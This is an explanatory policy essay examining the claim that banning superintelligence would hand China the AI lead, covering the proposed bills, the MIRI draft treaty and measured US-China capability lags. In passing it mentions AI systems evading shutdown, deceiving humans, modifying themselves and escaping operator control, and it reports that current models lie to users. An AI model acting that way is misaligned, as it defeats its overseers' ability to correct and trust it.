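# The argument that banning superintelligence would hand the AI lead to China

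## What the argument claims and who makes it

The ceding argument is the claim that a Western ban on superintelligence would give the lead in artificial intelligence to China or another authoritarian rival, because the rival would not stop its own development. American politicians and think tanks raise it against proposals such as the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for prohibition that the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI) published in October 2025. They also raise it against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026.

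Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No company has built such a system. Definitions vary. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, require a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, though they concede that the field has no agreed definition. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold of systems that "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks. A ban with a lower threshold forbids more, and so gives up more to a rival that ignores it.

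Three other terms come up often. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialized chips in large data centers, which is why much of the dispute with China is about chips. Lag is the time between one country's best systems reaching a level of capability and another country's systems matching it. If an American model reaches some level in January and the first Chinese model to match it appears in August, China lags by seven months, regardless of what American developers have built in the meantime.

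The US government has adopted "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, but researchers mean something much narrower by the word. President Trump announced at the United Nations in September 2026 that official US documents would use the term, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. An executive order then directed the executive branch to replace the old terms with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer quoted in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, thinks the new usage exaggerates what current systems can do. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington and Beijing had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", he meant AI in general, though a reader could easily think the two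 governments were negotiating whether to build superhuman machines. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue covers model testing and communication about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the ceding argument has five premises.

1. The ban binds only the West. This is true of a unilateral ban, one that binds a country whether or not others adopt it. It is false of a reciprocal commitment, a promise that takes effect, or stays in effect, only if named rivals stop too. The wording of a proposal tests this premise, so the wording comes first. Whether reciprocity is obtainable is a longer matter, and it depends on who should commit first, what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far, and what happens to a state that refuses or cheats.
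2. The rival continues. Two kinds of evidence bear on this: what Chinese officials and scientists say about the danger, and whether China is racing toward superintelligence at all or mostly spreading existing AI through its economy.
3. The rival gets there first. Here the test is the size of the American lead and how long it would survive a one-sided halt.
4. The rival can control and use what it builds. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. If that happened in China, Beijing would have won nothing. The test is whether any winner could control a superintelligence, and whether a lead would let it impose its will on others.
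5. That outcome is worse than what would happen without a ban. This one is a comparison, and to test it one has to put numbers, however rough, on both sides. The alternative to a ban is a continuing race, which the United States might lose anyway, or win and then regret.

The full conclusion depends on all five premises. If, for illustration, someone is 80 percent confident in each of the four factual premises, taking the earlier ones as given at each step, she should be about 41 percent confident (0.8 to the fourth power) that all four are true. That would still be an alarming chance of living under a hostile power's terms. Doubt about a single premise therefore lowers the probability but doesn't refute the argument. The conclusion then depends on whether the remaining danger outweighs the danger of racing, which is the comparison made in the last premise.

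### The argument in its holders' words

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave the fullest short version of the argument on September 3, 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, wrote that the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage", since "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). He also warned of a "decisive lead in the most important general-purpose technology of the coming decades" that would undermine American competitiveness and security.

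Castro added that a ban would do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. If superintelligence is dangerous and China builds it, Americans are exposed to the danger even if Congress has banned the technology at home. That is a serious objection to a unilateral ban, even for someone who fears the technology more than she fears Beijing. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case, because if a Chinese superintelligence would endanger everyone, it's no longer clear that Beijing would gain a strategic advantage by building it. Castro does not discuss whether Beijing could control a superintelligence. He also does not mention that the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence anywhere. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes that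 provision.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar case against the Statement on Superintelligence in "AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress" in October 2025. Roussel and colleagues quote his warning that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The supporting example was Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Wu's announcement came before the Statement, but Roussel and colleagues place it shortly after, which would make it look like a Chinese response to a Western call to stop. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) cites an NBC News article on Alibaba's plans dated October 4, and the Statement appeared on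 October 22. The roadmap is therefore evidence that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but it doesn't show how China would respond if America stopped.

Pethokoukis (2026) has since presented the argument as a thought experiment in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asking readers to imagine that the company unveiling a powerful new AI in late 2022 was Alibaba, Tencent or a mysterious startup called DeepSeek. This makes the stakes vivid, but it also assumes that the rival got there first, which is one of the things a skeptic would want shown.

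Roussel and colleagues state the argument most precisely, though they go on to argue against it. If the United States stops while China continues, it falls behind, so racing remains the "dominant strategy", the best choice whatever the other side does, even when both sides accept that the race could end in catastrophe. (Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement.) This is a stronger claim than most politicians make, because it implies that America should keep racing even if China has verifiably stopped. The ordinary version of the argument gives no reason to race in that case.

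In September 2026 the argument became prominent at the top of the US government, though it was usually aimed at more than a ban on superintelligence. Several leading AI companies had just endorsed slowing down. Asked about this on television, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that losing America's edge over China "would be a national security threat" (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium on AI development, "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). In the same remarks he said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." These positions are hard to reconcile, because if slowing down would lose America its edge, it would do so whether Congress or the companies chose it. One could answer that companies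 can reverse a voluntary slowdown faster than Congress can repeal a law, but Johnson did not say so. He said he would leave the decision to the companies because they understand the technology better.

Bessent has described the stakes in the strongest terms. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told a Breitbart News event on September 8, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He said the defense budget would not protect the country if China pulled away. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him stating the argument's premise about China: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Neither account reports him giving evidence that China won't pause. Bloomberg interpreted his remarks as aimed at Americans who object to data centers in their neighborhoods. Trump had warned in late August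 that the same backlash risked giving China the upper hand.

Others add a moral claim to the strategic one. At a Hudson Institute event in June, Representative Brian Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", and Senator Jim Banks spoke of "a moral race", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. The moral claim is a reason to prefer American leadership to Chinese leadership, assuming that somebody leads and stays in control.

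Trump's position goes further than the ceding argument supports. At the UN he said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026). Johnson also rejected a transnational regulator, though he expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another". The ceding argument is that a ban would bind only the West, so it doesn't apply to a ban that really bound China. Anyone who also opposes a ban of that kind must have another reason, perhaps about sovereignty, verification or the benefits of the technology. Such reasons may be good, but they need a defense that doesn't rely on China's refusal to stop.

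### How the China race entered American policy

The fear of losing an AI race to China predates the debate over superintelligence. It dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its history from that point, drawing on a forthcoming paper its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. By 2018 the race had become an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

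Defense contractors used the same fear to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million defense contract in 2022. The National Security Commission on AI, under former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called in 2021 for a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips.

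After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a set of ideas spread in Washington that turned a trade and defense rivalry into the present argument. Transformer lists three: "short timelines" (human-level AI is close), "fast takeoffs" (the jump to it will be abrupt), and "decisive strategic advantage" (the first country to make the jump will dominate for good). Short timelines make a pause now look fatal, while a pause in a slower contest might do little harm. In a fast takeoff, a lag of a few months could matter enormously, because the leader's systems would improve beyond reach before the follower caught up. Decisive advantage makes the loss permanent. Without it, a country that fell behind could hope to recover, as countries in technological contests often have.

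Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, joined these ideas in his widely read essay "Situational Awareness" (2024). He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to the importance of human-level AI, held that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy to beat China. The case against a ban follows almost directly: if survival depends on arriving first, a country that stops has forfeited it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related plan the same year, in which allied democracies would scale up quickly while denying rivals the chips to follow. (He has since called for slowing the frontier.)

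Trump continued to treat AI as a race with China but changed the policy that went with it. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, and calls for deregulation followed. Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". In a House hearing titled "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership", Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that European rules and state mandates were burdening American AI developers. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, described the tactic of invoking China to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

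That history shows that people have used the race with China to justify military contracts, export controls, light rules on facial recognition and new data centers. Almost any restriction on an American company puts it at some disadvantage to a Chinese one, so pointing out that a restriction would help China doesn't show whether the disadvantage would be ruinous or small. Judging that requires asking how much the restriction would help China, and how.

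### What a speaker's interest does and doesn't show

The ceding argument shouldn't be dismissed as lobbying, even though many of its promoters profit from it. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invested mainly in the energy, chips and data centers he urged the country to build.

A chip investor with a stake in the conclusion can still be right that China would keep building. But a speaker's stake matters when we would otherwise take their word for something. Wang was selling to the Pentagon when he gave his figure for Chinese spending, so a legislator should want that number from someone who wasn't. Outsiders can measure how far China lags, and they can examine each of the argument's factual premises without trusting the person who asserts it.

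The same standard applies to critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with a long-standing focus on catastrophic risk. The foundation also funds the residency held by the article's author. None of this refutes the article's history of how companies used the race story. The article also suggests that the story is wrong about China's actual priorities, but even a fully accurate history of the companies can't establish that without evidence from China. The author also accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

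### Some advantage, or subordination

People use the same words to make two different claims. The weak version is that a ban would lose the West some advantage, through lost sales, slower research, and allies buying Chinese systems instead. ITIF (2025) made a similar claim in December 2025, arguing that nations that restrict inquiry "fall behind". The strong version is that a ban would lead to subordination, because China would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" and Aschenbrenner's talk of survival are both examples of the strong version.

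Roussel and colleagues model the winner's advantage as a number, W, where 0 means there is no advantage to coming first and 1 means the winner takes everything. The weak version of the argument is compatible with a low W, while the strong version puts W at or near 1.

The weak version is easy to believe because it requires only that the work toward superintelligence be useful, even if no one ever builds one. But governments accept this kind of drawback whenever they regulate something dangerous, and a supporter of a ban can grant the weak version and still think the ban worth having. The strong version, if true, would be a nearly conclusive objection to a unilateral ban, provided that racing did not carry a comparable danger. It also requires much more, since the rival must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, and turn its lead into power before anyone can respond.

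The usual mistake is to prove the weak version of the argument and then assert the strong one. Castro moves from "a strategic advantage" to "a decisive lead" in consecutive sentences, supported only by the claim that China will not stop. Continued Chinese work would be enough to justify "a strategic advantage", but "a decisive lead" also depends on how far behind China starts and what exactly the United States would have stopped doing. A law against superintelligence alone would leave existing AI in American factories, hospitals and armed forces, while a general moratorium of the sort Johnson was rejecting would also halt the development of successors to those systems.

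## What the proposed bans cover and whom they bind

Whether a ban would give China any advantage depends first on its wording, and the proposals differ a great deal. Whom a ban binds and when it starts and ends affect whether only the West would stop, as the argument assumes. What it prohibits and what it leaves legal determine how much the West would give up by stopping.

A proposed ban's operative wording determines what it covers and whom it binds, and headlines are a poor guide to that wording. For example, Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* is about a bill in the US Congress, and an act of Congress cannot bind a laboratory in Beijing.

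### A statement and a draft treaty

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Neither condition depends on what a rival does, and the Statement names no country and sets no date. It is a public appeal that binds nobody, so a government that wanted to act on it would have to decide whether to stop alone or wait for others. Pethokoukis attacked it as a "unilateral moratorium", which is only one way of carrying it out, but a signatory who replies that it was always meant to be global is also going beyond its wording.

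The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has worked out what a prohibition between states could look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and the coalition would then try to bring in nearly every other state.

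The draft restricts AI mainly by capping the computation used to train it, counted in operations (single steps of arithmetic). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. To make compliance verifiable, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia data-center chips, about $500,000 for 16 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

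These limits are low enough to cover models that were not the most capable of their day. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the limit. A limit on computation alone would also weaken with time, because better methods let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. At that rate, in about two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ now. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a restriction they admit is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

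The draft would leave much legal, including the use of existing AI systems and the development of specialized ones such as self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades. The draft suggests lifting it only when researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and other safeguards are in place against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

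### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bind people and companies under American law. Commentators often confuse the dates of its announcement and its release. On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Casar announced what Sanders's office called "forthcoming legislation" and published a one-page summary. They released the bill itself on September 23. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, on September 24, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

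The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. The summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, the sponsors' press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

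Dropping the word "match" makes the ban much narrower. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI at about human level. Brockman had a product to promote, but if he was right, a ban using the first definition would have outlawed a system that was already on sale. The second definition would cover it only if it surpassed people in most domains. Castro's warning for ITIF was a response to the announcement, so it may not apply to the later wording.

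Besides superintelligence, the bill bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, quotes this part of the text in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill lists six such traits, and a system needs only one of them to be illegal. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* suggest that the other five are evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

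Separately, the bill would pause advanced AI development. The Standard reports that the pause applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning adapts a finished model through further training), and companies could not deploy any they had not already released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

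Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for a reckless violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to build superintelligence. Employees without decision-making power could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its license and assets and be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

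The foreign-policy clause is much weaker, since it only obliges the government to try. US policy would be to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures "such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. Neither the sponsors' summaries nor the press accounts of the bill describe any provision that would delay, suspend or lift the ban if China continued development. Both events that would end the pause are domestic, so the ban would still bind every American developer even if China refused every agreement.

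| Proposal | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it prohibits | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Nobody; it names no country | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Developing superintelligence | All other AI |
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | The United States, China and every other state that joins | Once in force, possibly for decades | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research toward superintelligence; large unmonitored groups of chips | Existing AI; specialized systems; training below 10²² freely, and up to 10²⁴ with approval |
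| The Act's ban | People and companies under US law | Permanently | Superintelligence; any system with a precursor trait | Systems with none of the traits |
| The Act's pause | People and companies under US law | Until the new department is staffed and has issued rules | Training or altering systems of 10²⁵ operations or more; deploying unreleased ones | Using systems already released; training below the threshold |

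The Senate version of the Act went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Act's prospects are still poor, though better than they were in September. When Sanders and Casar unveiled it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers on November 3. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, urged her party to put the pause, regulation of the industry and the ban at the top of its agenda. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a legislator could support any one of these without the others.

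Both bills were still in committee after the election. Bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress convenes in January 2027. To become law, the bills would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, while the Act would require federal approval. The order is better evidence of what he would do than his statement to the UN that "we will only encourage superintelligence", in which he used the word for AI in general.

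### Whether the bans are meant to be global

Supporters of a ban often answer the argument that it would hand China the lead by saying that they want everyone to stop, including China. Casar, for example, said on September 23 that the bill "pushes for international agreements so that no one, anywhere," builds AI too powerful to control.

A treaty like the MIRI draft would not bind only the West, because China would be one of its two leading members. Until the treaty takes effect it forbids nothing, so proposing it would not make the United States lose ground, but it would not stop AI development anywhere either. Scher and colleagues say plainly that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign today. A treaty could still fail if a signatory cheated or a capable state stayed out, but those enforcement problems would affect every member.

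The draft lists among its drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", a line opponents could quote against it. Under the agreement, the United States could no longer use its lead to reach superintelligence first, so the lead would lose most of its strategic value, but it would not pass to China. Chinese developers would face the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which is below what DeepSeek has already used, while American companies could go on running the models they have. Americans who want to stay ahead indefinitely would still have reason to dislike this outcome.

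The reply fails for the Act. Its sponsors plainly want a worldwide ban, but the law they wrote would apply at home before any international agreement is sought. The first premise of the ceding argument would therefore be true of the Act from the day it takes effect until an agreement binds China.

MIRI's researchers reject the race entirely and want to halt AI development for decades, but they accept part of the objection and consider a unilateral ban inadequate. "For a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries," they write, and they expect that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up within months.

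On the day of the unveiling, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Roll Call reports him saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a reasonable argument for binding rules over voluntary ones, but it doesn't answer the objection about China, because a company that wants Beijing to sign first could accept a binding rule as soon as Beijing did.

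He could have pointed to the export controls, the only part of the Act that might slow China without its consent. If the United States kept enough chips from Chinese developers, the halt would be less one-sided than the Act's text suggests. But the United States has had broad controls since 2022, and it can tighten them without a domestic ban. The Act also leaves the choice of measures to the executive branch. A supporter who relies on this clause should name a specific control and estimate how much delay it would add to what existing controls already cause.

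Other advocates of restraint start with an agreement between the United States and China. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit, but he did not endorse their ban. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, which would be far less than a ban.

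A legislator who likes the Act's prohibitions but is troubled by the first premise could amend the Act. The ban could take effect only when China adopts an equivalent one, or it could take effect at once and lapse after a fixed period if China has not. Either change would make the ban reciprocal rather than unilateral, but it would also let Beijing block or end an American law by doing nothing. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it will see little sense in that, and there are arguments for moving first that don't depend on a guaranteed response. But the bill should state whether the ban depends on China's response, so that voters can see the choice.

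A British bill has the same structure on a smaller scale. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI, that aims to prevent superintelligence "within the UK and beyond", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. That aim gives Parliament no power over developers abroad, and private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

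### What the West would give up

If the first premise holds and the United States stops alone, how much it loses depends on how much AI development short of superintelligence the ban also prohibits.

A law that banned only systems exceeding humans in most domains would change little at first, since existing AI would stay in use and companies could keep improving it up to that limit. But the country would give up the option of building systems beyond the limit. If such systems would confer decisive power, that option could be worth more than all the AI that stayed legal. Keeping current AI legal is therefore quite a good answer to the weak version of the ceding argument, which is about lost sales and slower research, but it doesn't answer the strong version, which is about decisive power.

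A law this narrow could come into play too late, because nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it, and by the time a test showed that a model exceeded human ability, the forbidden system would already exist. For this reason Scher and colleagues want conservative limits that stop development well before the danger point. Even under the narrow law, a cautious company might stay well short of superintelligence, since recklessness could bring 20 years in prison. But an effective ban on superintelligence has to forbid some AI that isn't superintelligent, which makes it hard to avoid giving up something useful.

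The Act's pause would set American companies back immediately, though it would not halt all their work. A company could still train a system with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, both of which fall below 10²⁵ operations on the estimates above. If training efficiency kept tripling each year and the threshold did not change, a legal training run in two years could match one nine times larger today. The pause would stop the largest training runs. The prohibition on altering covered systems would also prevent a company from retraining a released model to correct a known weakness.

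The length of the pause would matter more than any other detail. The United States might keep its lead through a pause of a few months but lose it over several years. The sponsors tie the end of the pause to the staffing of a cabinet department whose head the president appoints. A president who disliked the law could be slow to make the appointment, although he might hurry because delay would prolong a pause he opposed. A fixed end date, with renewal by a vote of Congress, would let a legislator estimate the loss in advance.

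The list of precursor traits could have the largest effect. Schlangen argues in Reason that it would outlaw today's leading models. He cites the sponsors' press release, in which they said that current AI can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. He also cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of an earlier period, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the word "automate" in the bill has no such qualifier.

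Schlangen is hostile to the bill, but his reading is hard to fault on this point. The trait of deceiving humans supports his reading, since Scher and colleagues, who are on the other side of the debate, report that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. A court could read the traits more narrowly than the press release does, perhaps by requiring that a system carry out research from start to finish, but few executives would want to be the test case.

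Tom's Guide says that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is compatible with Schlangen's reading, because a weaker model may have none of the traits, while the companies' most capable systems would be the most likely to have them. The new department could also order a company to modify a system, so a model might be allowed if its developer could remove the offending ability. It is doubtful that developers can do that reliably, since the same companies have been trying to train deception out of their models for years.

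On the broad reading, the United States would have to withdraw or cut back its best existing systems, because the bill forbids possessing them as well as building them. China's best systems would become the most capable in legal use almost at once, without a Chinese breakthrough. Castro's claim that a ban would hand Beijing an advantage is much stronger against this provision than against the ban on superintelligence itself, though it doesn't establish that the advantage would be decisive. A supporter who says that the Act only bans a technology nobody has built is leaving out this provision.

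The sponsors could reduce this drawback by defining the traits more tightly, for example by requiring a measured level of ability or exempting systems already in use. Casar may be moving toward a narrower bill. In an interview released on November 11, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs better AI, should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Act, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and, according to Schlangen, never defines it.

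A skinny bill would leave far more AI legal than the Act does. It would also forbid the process most likely to produce a fast takeoff, in which even a small lead could become permanent. Whether an American ban on that process would leave it to China depends on how close Chinese developers are to having it.

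## How large the lead is and how long it would survive a one-sided halt

The best Chinese AI models are roughly six or seven months behind the best American ones. If the United States stopped alone and Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would match today's best American systems in about that time. Reaching superintelligence could then take them anywhere from a few more months to decades.

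Researchers compare the two countries by lag in months, benchmark gap, compute share and chip output. A benchmark gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same standard set of test tasks. Compute share compares how much compute each country has, and chip output compares how much each adds in a year. Lags and benchmark gaps describe what existing models can do, while compute and chips affect what each country can build next.

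### The lag in months

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from the scoring of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields, including mathematics, software engineering and cyberattacks. DeepSeek's closest American match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

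The ability scores also show how much difference an eight-month lead makes. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. So if DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

Chinese developers have since done somewhat better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched the overall ability of an American model from December, a lag of six months. In cyberattacks alone, it matched a model from February, a lag of four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That range covers only open-weight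 models, which anyone can download and run. Both ends of it come from GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, the model performed about as well as an American model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as one released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the second test weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and it warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

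The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch recently put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, as saying six to nine months. President Trump's claim of a year or more is higher than these recent estimates but within the range Epoch has recorded.

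All of these lags show how long Chinese developers took to match a model that already existed, and the next match could take longer. In April 2026 two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI says its figure of four to seven months is not a forecast of whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

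An early test suggests that Chinese models may take a while to catch up with the best American ones. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved breaking into a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best American models managed on about 20. The evaluators used few benchmarks and called the results preliminary. Still, Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and clearly behind the American leaders on both tests. Nobody can measure its gap with the American models in months until a Chinese model matches their results.

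### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lead. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. (American companies also release open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed, but the strongest open-weight models have lately been Chinese.) Epoch AI also reports an average gap of eight points on its index over the same period. It has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so a gain of eight points takes about seven months. Eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The same gap can therefore be reported as four, seven or eight months.

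Estimates of the lead depend on how it is measured, because companies release models at intervals and the frontier rises in steps. A Chinese model will rarely have exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can measure the gap from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one, from the one scoring just below it, or from a smooth line drawn through all the American models. The first two methods bias the answer in opposite directions, and scaling01 prefers the smooth line. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's score for DeepSeek-V3.2 has a confidence interval about six points wide, equivalent to five months of progress.

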